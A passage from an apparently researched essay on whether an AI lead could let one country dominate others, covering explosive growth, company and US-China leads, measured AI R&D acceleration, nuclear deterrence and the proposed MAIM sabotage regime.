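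Whether one country could outgrow the rest depends largely on how fast it could double its factories. China produces about 20% of world output, so it would have to quadruple its output to match everyone else, assuming theirs stayed the same. Doing that in six months would mean doubling every three months. Israel produces about 0.5% and would have to double about every 24 days to match the rest in the same time. Davidson accepts that a country could outgrow the rest if it passed half of world output in time, but he thinks it's hard to know whether physical capital could double in under three months so soon after the software explosion.

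They also disagreed about how much bargaining power ASML and similar companies would have. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader's superintelligence could steal ASML's data, buy the company or bribe its employees to leave. Davidson replied that ASML already protects itself against theft, and that rebuilding its machines from scratch would take many months. He thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might sabotage other AI projects for years, which would leave ASML with no runner-up to work with.

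### Why economists doubt explosive growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists from October 2025 to February 2026. They expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in 2050, with an 80% chance that it would be between 1% and 7%.

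At those rates, a larger economy would gain little from its size. In Davidson's example, a leader that was 14 years ahead became 128 times as large as its follower. With the same 14-year lead, it would be only about 1.6 times as large if growth reached 3.5% a year, and about 2.6 times as large at 7%.

Some of the economists pointed out that electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of energy and chips, or thought that tasks only people can do would hold back the rest of the economy. Several noted that no developed country has ever sustained growth of 10% or more. This last reason is fairly weak, because before the Industrial Revolution no country had sustained growth of 2% either. The point about human tasks is also much weaker if robots can do nearly all physical work.

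Shortages are harder to dismiss as an obstacle. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column based on a 2026 paper by Davidson and colleagues, argues that AI may create new feedback loops, and that economists need to account for improvements in both computing power and software. Better software doesn't require new power stations, but to outgrow the world a country would need factories that can build more factories, and nobody has yet built one that can do this without people.

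## How large today's leads are and how fast rivals catch up

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about what a country could do with a six-month lead. Leads that long are unusual between today's AI companies. Estimates of how far China trails the United States range from a few months to two years, depending on what people count.

### Leads between companies

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking of AI models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Such changes are now routine. The research institute Epoch AI combines 37 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year, until February 2024. The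 Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed hands 17 times by June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

By Kokotajlo's conversion, a seven-week lead would be worth 30 years only if progress were about 220 times faster than normal. But seven weeks is a single model's lead, and companies often overtake their own models. Epoch AI lists the record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first was o1-mini in September 2024, followed by o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. All except the Gemini model come from OpenAI, so only two of the four changes moved the lead to another company. OpenAI led this list for more than six months before Google overtook it.

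The margins are also small. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and o1 scored 142.7, but their uncertainty ranges overlap, so o1 may still have been the better model. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress.

A company could still gain a lasting lead later, even though the top position changes often today. If AI begins to do most AI research, whichever company is ahead at the time could pull away from the others.

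### Closed and open models

Most of the leading American companies sell access to their models without releasing the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough chips can run their models. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI.

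The four-month lag and the 8-point gap don't quite match. At 14 points a year, models gain less than 5 points in four months and take about seven months to gain 8. The lag usually measures how long ago a closed model reached the level that open models have now. If closed models gained 8 points in those four months, they were improving faster than usual, perhaps because progress comes in jumps. An open-weight developer improving at the usual rate would then need about seven months to match today's best closed model.

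### The United States and China

The open-weight figure roughly indicates China's position, because DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish their weights. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a fuller comparison, using figures from late 2025 and covering computing power, models and applications separately.

Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that its advantage was growing. He considered this equivalent to a lead of one to two years, or half to one generation of models, where a generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. He thought America's advantage in models came mostly from its advantage in chips. He found no strong evidence for some people's claim that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2 got more out of each chip.

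China's best chance is in applications. It already outperforms America in most advanced manufacturing, and its government can override worries about jobs or copyright. Alexander describes a fast-follower strategy in which China would spend about ten years catching up in chipmaking. Meanwhile, it would use smuggled chips and copied ideas to keep its models one to two years behind America's instead of four or five. America might then have GPT-7 answering questions in a data centre while China had a GPT-6 equivalent running factories and flying drones. Alexander thinks the strategy makes sense only for a country that doesn't expect superintelligence, because if America reached superintelligence first, a lead of one or two years could matter much more than drones.

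The American advantage in chips depends partly on American policy. In late 2025, Chinese companies were training their best-known models mainly on American chips that they had stockpiled before export controls or that smugglers had brought in through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Alexander cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which projected how much computing power each country would add in 2026. If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, we can convert the other advantages into years in the same way.

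| Policy | New American computing power in 2026, relative to China's | Worth in time |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 times | 1.5 to 3 years |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 times | 1 to 2 years |
| America allows direct sales of advanced chips | About 2 times | 4 to 7 months |

On these figures, smuggling reduces America's lead by about a third, and direct sales would reduce it by about 80% compared with no smuggling. In one of the think tank's scenarios, very large sales put China ahead. These projections cover only new chips. Each country's total computing power would change more gradually because of the chips it already owns.

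Supporters of selling American chips to China argue that the chips on offer are second-rate. Alexander replies that the talks in late 2025 were about the chip with the best performance for its price. Supporters also argue that China will have less reason to make its own chips if it can buy American ones. Alexander expects China to do both, because it has long wanted to be self-sufficient and its government can keep funding chipmakers that lose customers. Some people also say that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to be efficient. Alexander sees no sign of this in their models, and notes that nobody recommends a chip shortage as a way to help American companies.

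He also dismisses the idea that a smaller lead would keep China from panicking and trying harder. Katzke and Futerman's argument about preventive war supports that idea more than he allows. Even so, it would be an odd reason to sell chips if the aim is to stay as far ahead as possible.

Alexander's estimate of one to two years is much longer than the four months by which open-weight models trail. The two figures are from different dates, and not every open-weight model is Chinese. Open models may also do better on tests than in ordinary use. But the difference is probably also partly because followers don't have to repeat all of the leader's work. Alexander says that most advances in one country quickly reach the other, by diffusion or theft.

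### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to read what the leader publishes, but the leading companies have partly stopped publishing. When outside researchers studied Anthropic's progress in 2026, the company removed most of the evidence they found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Competitors can still learn from a new product that something is possible.

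Hiring is harder to stop. An engineer who changes jobs brings years of experience, including knowledge of what didn't work. Alexander mentions that Mark Zuckerberg offered as much as $1 billion to a single AI researcher. A company can pay people to stay, but rivals can offer more. A government can make it difficult for researchers to work for a foreign rival, but that doesn't stop them from moving between two American companies.

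Followers can also train on a leader's outputs, which researchers call distillation. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves it much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. The leader can close suspicious accounts and limit how many questions each customer asks, but it can't stop distillation completely while it sells access, because customers pay to see the answers. Distillation is more useful for getting close to a leader than for overtaking it.

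Better security makes spies less likely to steal the weights, and Alexander notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights. A company can also choose not to release its own weights openly, but it can't stop its competitors from releasing theirs. If the third-best developer publishes a model, everyone behind it catches up to that level. Only governments could prevent that, and they would need the agreement of every country with a developer close to the front.

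A leader can therefore control what it publishes and releases, and can make it slower or more expensive for rivals to distill its models, hire its staff or steal from it, but it can't prevent them from making the same discoveries themselves.

Chips are harder to copy than software because a follower can't download them. In a January 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, reprinted in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman wrote that AI software may be easy to copy but the hardware, infrastructure and skilled people behind it are much harder to reproduce. They think chip controls would become "essentially useless" if China built a good alternative to American chips, but would still give the United States some time if China caught up mainly through distillation or theft.

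### What released models hide

Public rankings mostly leave out unreleased models. Anthropic had three in 2026, known publicly as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that their training ended in July, August–September and September–October, respectively.

The blogger thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is a version of Model 3. Fable 5.2 is the same model with stricter safeguards. So the model that took first place in November had finished its main training roughly two months earlier, and Anthropic already had a successor. An early version of Model 3 was also better at AI research than the released version.

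If open-weight models are four months behind released models, and released models are two months behind internal ones, the full gap is about six months. But the follower may have unreleased models too. Nobody has published a comparison of the best internal systems at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies, so outsiders don't know who is ahead or by how much.

Keeping a model private also protects a lead, since competitors can't distil a model they can't use. But the company gives up sales, which was Christiano's objection to Kokotajlo's secretive project. A two-month delay costs much less than the years of secrecy Kokotajlo imagined.

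### Whether progress is speeding itself up

These gaps would matter more if AI had begun to speed up its own improvement. Public test scores show that progress has accelerated, but not that it is still accelerating. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the top score on its index began to rise 90% faster. Since September 2024 the top score has risen at a constant rate.

Epoch also tested whether progress sped up on four measures. On three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. An invention that raises the rate of progress once would produce this pattern, whereas in an intelligence explosion the line would keep getting steeper. However, several curves that bend upwards also fit the individual measures well, so the data don't rule out an intelligence explosion.

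The best evidence from inside a company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and saw test scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

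METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

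METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. By that estimate, if Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI helped mostly by assisting researchers. McCandlish says METR found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

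There are several reasons to be careful with the doubling. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), in its account of METR's caveats, notes that tests favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make its recent progress look better by comparison. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted it.

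Staff impressions are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Programmers who finish their code sooner may still have to wait for experiments to run.

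A doubling of pace isn't yet an intelligence explosion. If Anthropic stayed at twice its old pace, it would make six years of progress in the next three. If its pace doubled again every year, to 4 and then 8 times the old one, it would make 14 years of progress. Published estimates of the speedup rose from at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and then METR's 1.9 within about two months. But METR's figure is higher than Haiku's because it includes newer, unreleased models, so the increase doesn't prove that the pace rose over those weeks.

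Opinions changed a good deal after the report. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. More recently, he extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. thezvi quotes him, among others, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successor without people. According to the same post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

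According to thezvi, the result means AI progress is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, and a simple extrapolation would bring full self-improvement in less than a year. That extrapolation depends heavily on progress not hitting a bottleneck. METR saw no sign that shortages of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

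Anthropic has set a threshold for how far AI may speed up its research before stricter rules apply. It decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the threshold, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic's AI has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold.

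OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but METR studied only Anthropic. There is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at that company, and much less evidence that each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Sytsma's λx would be positive only if the leader also gained more from this than its followers, and nobody has measured that.

### What a four-month lead is worth

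To turn a lead in months into a lead in capability, we need to know how quickly capability doubles. A common measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli went from 5.5 to 4.5.

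By the formula 2^(L/D), a four-month lead makes the leader's time horizon 1.9 times the follower's if horizons double every 4.5 months, and twice the follower's if they double every four. If the follower's AI can do a task that takes a person four hours, the leader's can do one that takes about eight. This advantage is useful for a business but seems too small to disarm a nuclear power. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would make the leader's horizon 16 times the follower's, or 64 hours. At a doubling time of two weeks, the ratio would be more than 250.

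The lead may also change as progress speeds up. If a follower is four months behind when the leader's AI doubles the leader's rate of progress, how the lead changes depends on when the follower speeds up too.

| When the follower speeds up | How far behind it is a year later, at its own pace |
|---|---|
| Never | 16 months |
| Four months after the leader | 4 months, but with twice the gap in capability |
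| At the same time as the leader | 2 months |

The second row applies if a company speeds up only when its own AI reaches the necessary level. The third applies if the leader sells its AI to everyone, including its competitors' engineers. The first applies only if something, such as a lasting shortage of chips, stops the follower from ever getting AI that good. A leader that keeps its best model private for a few months is somewhere between the second row and the third, so its lead might not grow even if AI does much of the work.

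### Planning for more than one future

Sullivan and Feldman think American strategy shouldn't depend on a single guess about whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to build the best AI or planning to imitate it. With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds, four of which include superintelligence.

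| | China is racing | China isn't racing |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up is hard | A contest to arrive first, with the tightest export controls and perhaps a new Manhattan Project | America stands alone and has to decide how to use its lead |
| Catching up is easy | Superintelligence spreads widely, so defences matter more than containment | America has a short period alone before others follow |

If AI levels off, they see less reason for emergency spending. If copying is hard and China is racing, they expect a long, grinding contest in which research, robotics and manufacturing all matter. If copying is easy, they expect the contest to be more about whose systems other countries adopt. They want officials to think in probabilities, which according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university project, means choosing a most likely case and then testing policies against more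 dangerous ones.

Their second question is hard to answer with a yes or no. Followers now seem to copy models in months, but China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. The answer also depends on the first question. A four-month delay looks easy to make up when capability doubles every four months, but it could be far too long if capability doubled every two weeks. Sullivan and Feldman partly recognise this when they say that arriving first would matter even more if progress kept compounding, including where copying is quick.

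The answers can also affect each other. Tighter chip controls make catching up harder. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if America reached superintelligence. If the American government had planned for a China that was content to imitate, it could then find itself in a race just when its lead was most valuable.

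## Whether a technical lead can overcome nuclear deterrence and sabotage

A huge lead in wealth and technology doesn't let a country dictate to a nuclear-armed rival today. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic strength of North Korea. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on the issues it cares about most. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, make both comparisons on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They expect the same limit to apply to a country that leads in AI, unless AI lets it destroy its rivals' ability to strike back.

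### What a leader would need

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also have mobile missiles carried on trucks. As long as enough of these weapons would survive an attack, a dispute becomes what Winter-Levy calls a "balance of nerves". The side willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war over an issue tends to get its way, even if it is much poorer.

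The military advantage a leader needs therefore depends on what it demands. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a country with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear them. Subnuclear dominance might be enough to win a dispute over trade or a distant ally, but a leader that wanted to replace a nuclear power's government would probably need a strategic monopoly.

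A state with a lead in AI could try to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent by destroying all of the rival's nuclear weapons before they launch (strategists call this a "splendid first strike"), cutting the networks that carry launch orders, or shooting down the missiles in flight.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar barely works through seawater. Navies listen for them instead, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might detect faint traces of them by combining sonar, magnetic detectors, satellite images of wakes and reports from underwater drones. Defenders could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys, or keep their submarines close to home.

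The American navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well from the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. But it never tracked them well enough to make a disarming strike possible.

Missile trucks may be more vulnerable. American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than human analysts can look through, and AI could search it to shrink the area an attacker would have to bomb. But defenders can hide the trucks under netting or in tunnels, build dummies, or attack the satellites. Edward Geist of RAND thinks AI may help the side hiding weapons more than the side looking for them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI could become a "fog of war machine" that makes deception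 more effective and so keeps deterrence working.

A missile defence system has less than half an hour to track and hit missiles moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. The attacker can add decoys, which are often cheaper than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States may spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence system wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a city.

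Command networks are harder to assess. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, since they might delay retaliation while the attacker looked for the remaining weapons. But nuclear powers have backup systems and bunkers as deep as 700 metres. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

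### Why 95% may not be enough

The summary of the podcast *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026) concludes that a 95% effective first strike would change little, because the surviving 5% of weapons could still do unacceptable damage. China has about 600 warheads, according to the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, so 5% would be 30. In the interview, Winter-Levy uses a figure of 90%, which would leave 60.

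The need to hit everything at once makes the problem much harder. If the attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each hidden submarine or launcher, its chance of getting all of them is:

| Chance for each target | 10 targets | 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because a decoy that fooled the attacker once would probably fool it repeatedly.

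The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation. A navy can practise following the submarines it finds, but it can't easily tell how many it misses. Testing malicious software on a rival's real nuclear network could look like the start of an attack. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that listed the locations of all of China's weapons as certain.

Missile defence could help against the surviving warheads, but it would have to be extremely reliable. If 30 warheads survived and the attacker could stop each one with 90% reliability, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 30 would be about 4%. A 90% chance of stopping them all would require more than 99.6% reliability against each one.

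Some people think the ability to destroy most of an enemy's arsenal is useful even if it is imperfect. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", which means destroying as much of the arsenal as possible even if some of it survives. Its defenders say losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two. The ability to destroy 95% of a rival's weapons might also matter if nobody ever used it. A leader that expected to lose three cities instead of a hundred could threaten war more credibly, and its rival might back down. So Lalwani and Winter-Levy have a stronger case against a deliberate first strike than against the claim that such a capability would affect which side backs down in a crisis.

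### If AI improves faster than rivals can respond

Most of these limits apply only if the defender has time to react. Winter-Levy accepts that the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than other countries can adapt. A takeoff of weeks or months could open what he calls "windows of vulnerability".

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because new weapons arrived slowly. If the United States had suddenly acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first.

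In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of ordinary progress. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol, undersea sensing would already be 50 years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service.

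The example is hypothetical and assumes that only research into finding submarines speeds up. If research into hiding them stayed at its normal pace, the searchers would gain 90 years of progress on the hiders by 2040. If research into hiding them also became ten times faster, but six months later, the searchers would gain only about five years. A follower with good AI of its own is therefore in a much better position than one without it, although it can't rebuild its submarines as quickly as its research advances.

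Cost may be a bigger obstacle than physics to disarming a nuclear power. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that doing so has always been too expensive, but that AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with much better AI could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to watch the oceans, along with tens of thousands of interceptors in space. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million. If AI reduced the price of the interceptor to $100,000, defence would become cheaper than attack.

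But that is a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, and the side with the missiles could still add cheap decoys. Even a tenfold reduction looks difficult on Pimpale's figures. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and overheads account for about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall only two- or threefold, so the rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and production. A country that had outgrown its rivals economically might be able to pay for the system anyway.

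A country with an AI lead would need time to build a missile shield. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for its Golden Dome shield was three years. Rivals would see a shield or an ocean full of sensors and could respond, but they might not notice better software for searching existing satellite data. A short AI lead is therefore more likely to threaten missile trucks than to produce a working shield. The armed forces would still have to test the software and write new plans before any president could rely on it, and Winter-Levy expects that to take much longer than the breakthrough itself.

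*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. Russia, which has very little AI, might gradually become too weak to resist, and smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm. On this view, nuclear weapons mostly give a country time, which helps only if it can use that time to improve its AI.

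### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The one near-absolute lead in a decisive weapon was the United States' lead in atomic bombs. It tested its first in July 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until 29 August 1949.

The atomic bombs helped to end a war that Japan was already losing. Germany had surrendered in May 1945, before the first nuclear test. By August, Japan had lost most of its navy, an American blockade had cut off most of its imports, and firebombing had burned many of its cities. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two attacks and invaded Manchuria. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, and historians still disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet invasion each contributed.

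The monopoly achieved surprisingly little after that. It made America's promise to defend western Europe more credible and may have discouraged a Soviet attack, though it isn't clear that Stalin was planning one. He still refused to accept international control of nuclear technology. The monopoly also didn't stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that June. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but not the type that could carry atomic bombs. America and its allies flew food and coal into the city instead.

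The United States didn't use its atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet programme partly because it had very few bombs. It had about 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and a crew needed about two days to assemble each one. In 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. They also thought the Soviet army could still overrun much of western Europe.

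Americans were also tired of war. Their armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947. Lalwani and Winter-Levy add that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack and didn't want to look like the aggressor.

American leaders also thought they had more time. The Central Intelligence Agency expected the first Soviet bomb in mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest. It repeated this estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. Leaders who expected their monopoly to last four more years had little reason to start a war to protect it.

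The historian Niall Ferguson compares the present to the late 1940s and, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), calls American self-restraint in that period striking. But the United States had too few bombs to impose its will, though it could have done terrible damage, so the case is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. A country with superintelligence might not face the same shortage, because it could copy its software onto every chip it had, though it would still need factories to make weapons. Its public might also be less tired of war.

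In another way, Truman's position was easier, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons and couldn't have destroyed American cities in return, whereas Russia and China could today. Uncertain intelligence is the part of Truman's case most likely to recur. A leader won't know how long it has to act if it can't tell whether its rival is three months or three years behind.

### What rivals can do while a lead is opening

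A country that sees a rival pulling ahead can first protect its own deterrent. It can build more launchers and decoys, send more submarines to sea, or prepare to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack. Pimpale thinks this would work for a while but could become too expensive if the leader's costs kept falling. Protecting the deterrent can also make an accident more likely. Winter-Levy gives the example of a government that lets lower-ranking officers launch weapons because it fears losing contact with them.

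Weaker countries can also form a coalition. Russia has a larger nuclear arsenal than China but much weaker AI, so each could supply what the other lacks. In 2019 Vladimir Putin said that Russia was helping China build a system to warn of missile attacks. China could give Russia access to its best models. Such help requires trust, because the same systems might be useful for spying on an ally, but it could make it much harder for the country leading in AI to disarm either of them.

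Threats take fewer resources than sabotage or new weapons, but they have to be believable. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a single training run, but a threat against something else the leader needs might be more convincing. Ferguson suggests that China could try to gain control of Taiwan's chip factories without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and daring the United States to resist.

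The countries could also agree to limit interceptors, satellites or the computing power they use for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign a treaty that helped only the follower. The leader might sign one if it thought the alternative was sabotage.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a system of deterrence based on sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a country aggressively pursued a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. Countries that expected this would have no good reason to try.

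Rivals have a reason to intervene whether or not the leader can control its AI. They may end up at the mercy of a leader that can, and everyone is in danger if it can't. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* applies the same argument to the United States, which would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

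| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Spying | Reading developers' messages, watching their facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre or its power supply |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or power station |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, threatening unrelated targets |

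They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, since a large AI project is an easy target for hackers and insiders. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and would still be vulnerable to cyberattacks.

To keep the system stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that can tell such a project apart from ordinary commercial AI. They suggest that AI inspectors could eventually check a site and report only whether it was following the rules. They expect the standoff to delay superintelligence and give countries a reason to agree on inspections, but they don't want it to last for decades.

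Under MAIM, a country has to act before it suffers any harm, based on its judgement of someone else's research. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, follows an attack, which is usually obvious.

That judgement may be very difficult. Satellites can't show how good the AI inside a data centre is. Pruet and colleagues warn that discoveries made inside a small data centre might be "essentially impossible" for an adversary to see from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spies could read the developers' messages. That would help, but the spies would still have to understand them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that China could have an accurate picture of American AI and still fail to predict its consequences.

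It is also unclear where the red lines should be. A limit on the size of training runs would be fairly easy to check, but better algorithms would make it obsolete. A limit on how much AI research AI can do would address the danger more directly but be much harder to measure. Anthropic and a METR researcher already disagree about whether the company's AI has crossed such a limit. A foreign government would have less evidence and might have to decide whether to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining these thresholds among their "wicked problems", which have no purely technical solution.

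Covert sabotage is least likely to start a war if the victim mistakes it for an ordinary software failure, but then the victim doesn't learn that its rivals are willing to act. For deterrence to work, governments have to reveal some of what they can do, which also helps the other side protect itself.

The scheme may also leave rivals too little time to act. Suppose a rival needs two months to recognise an intelligence explosion, one to decide what to do and one to attack. Its attack would be complete eight months before the end of a year-long explosion, but a month after the end of a three-month one. IAPS expects takeoff to be slow enough for China to notice, but accepts that China could miss a very fast one. In a very slow takeoff, the United States might not gain a decisive advantage, so rivals would have less reason for sabotage.

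Pimpale adds that sabotage works only early on, because the leader will eventually have trained AIs good enough to keep it ahead. If the leader has copies of them elsewhere, destroying one data centre won't restore the old balance. In an earlier case of sabotage, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It didn't start a war, but Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

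MAIM is therefore most useful in a takeoff that lasts many months or a few years and depends on large data centres that rivals can watch. It gives a leader a good reason not to announce a bid for world domination, but a weaker reason not to make a series of smaller improvements that might eventually make domination possible.

### Being able to dominate and choosing to

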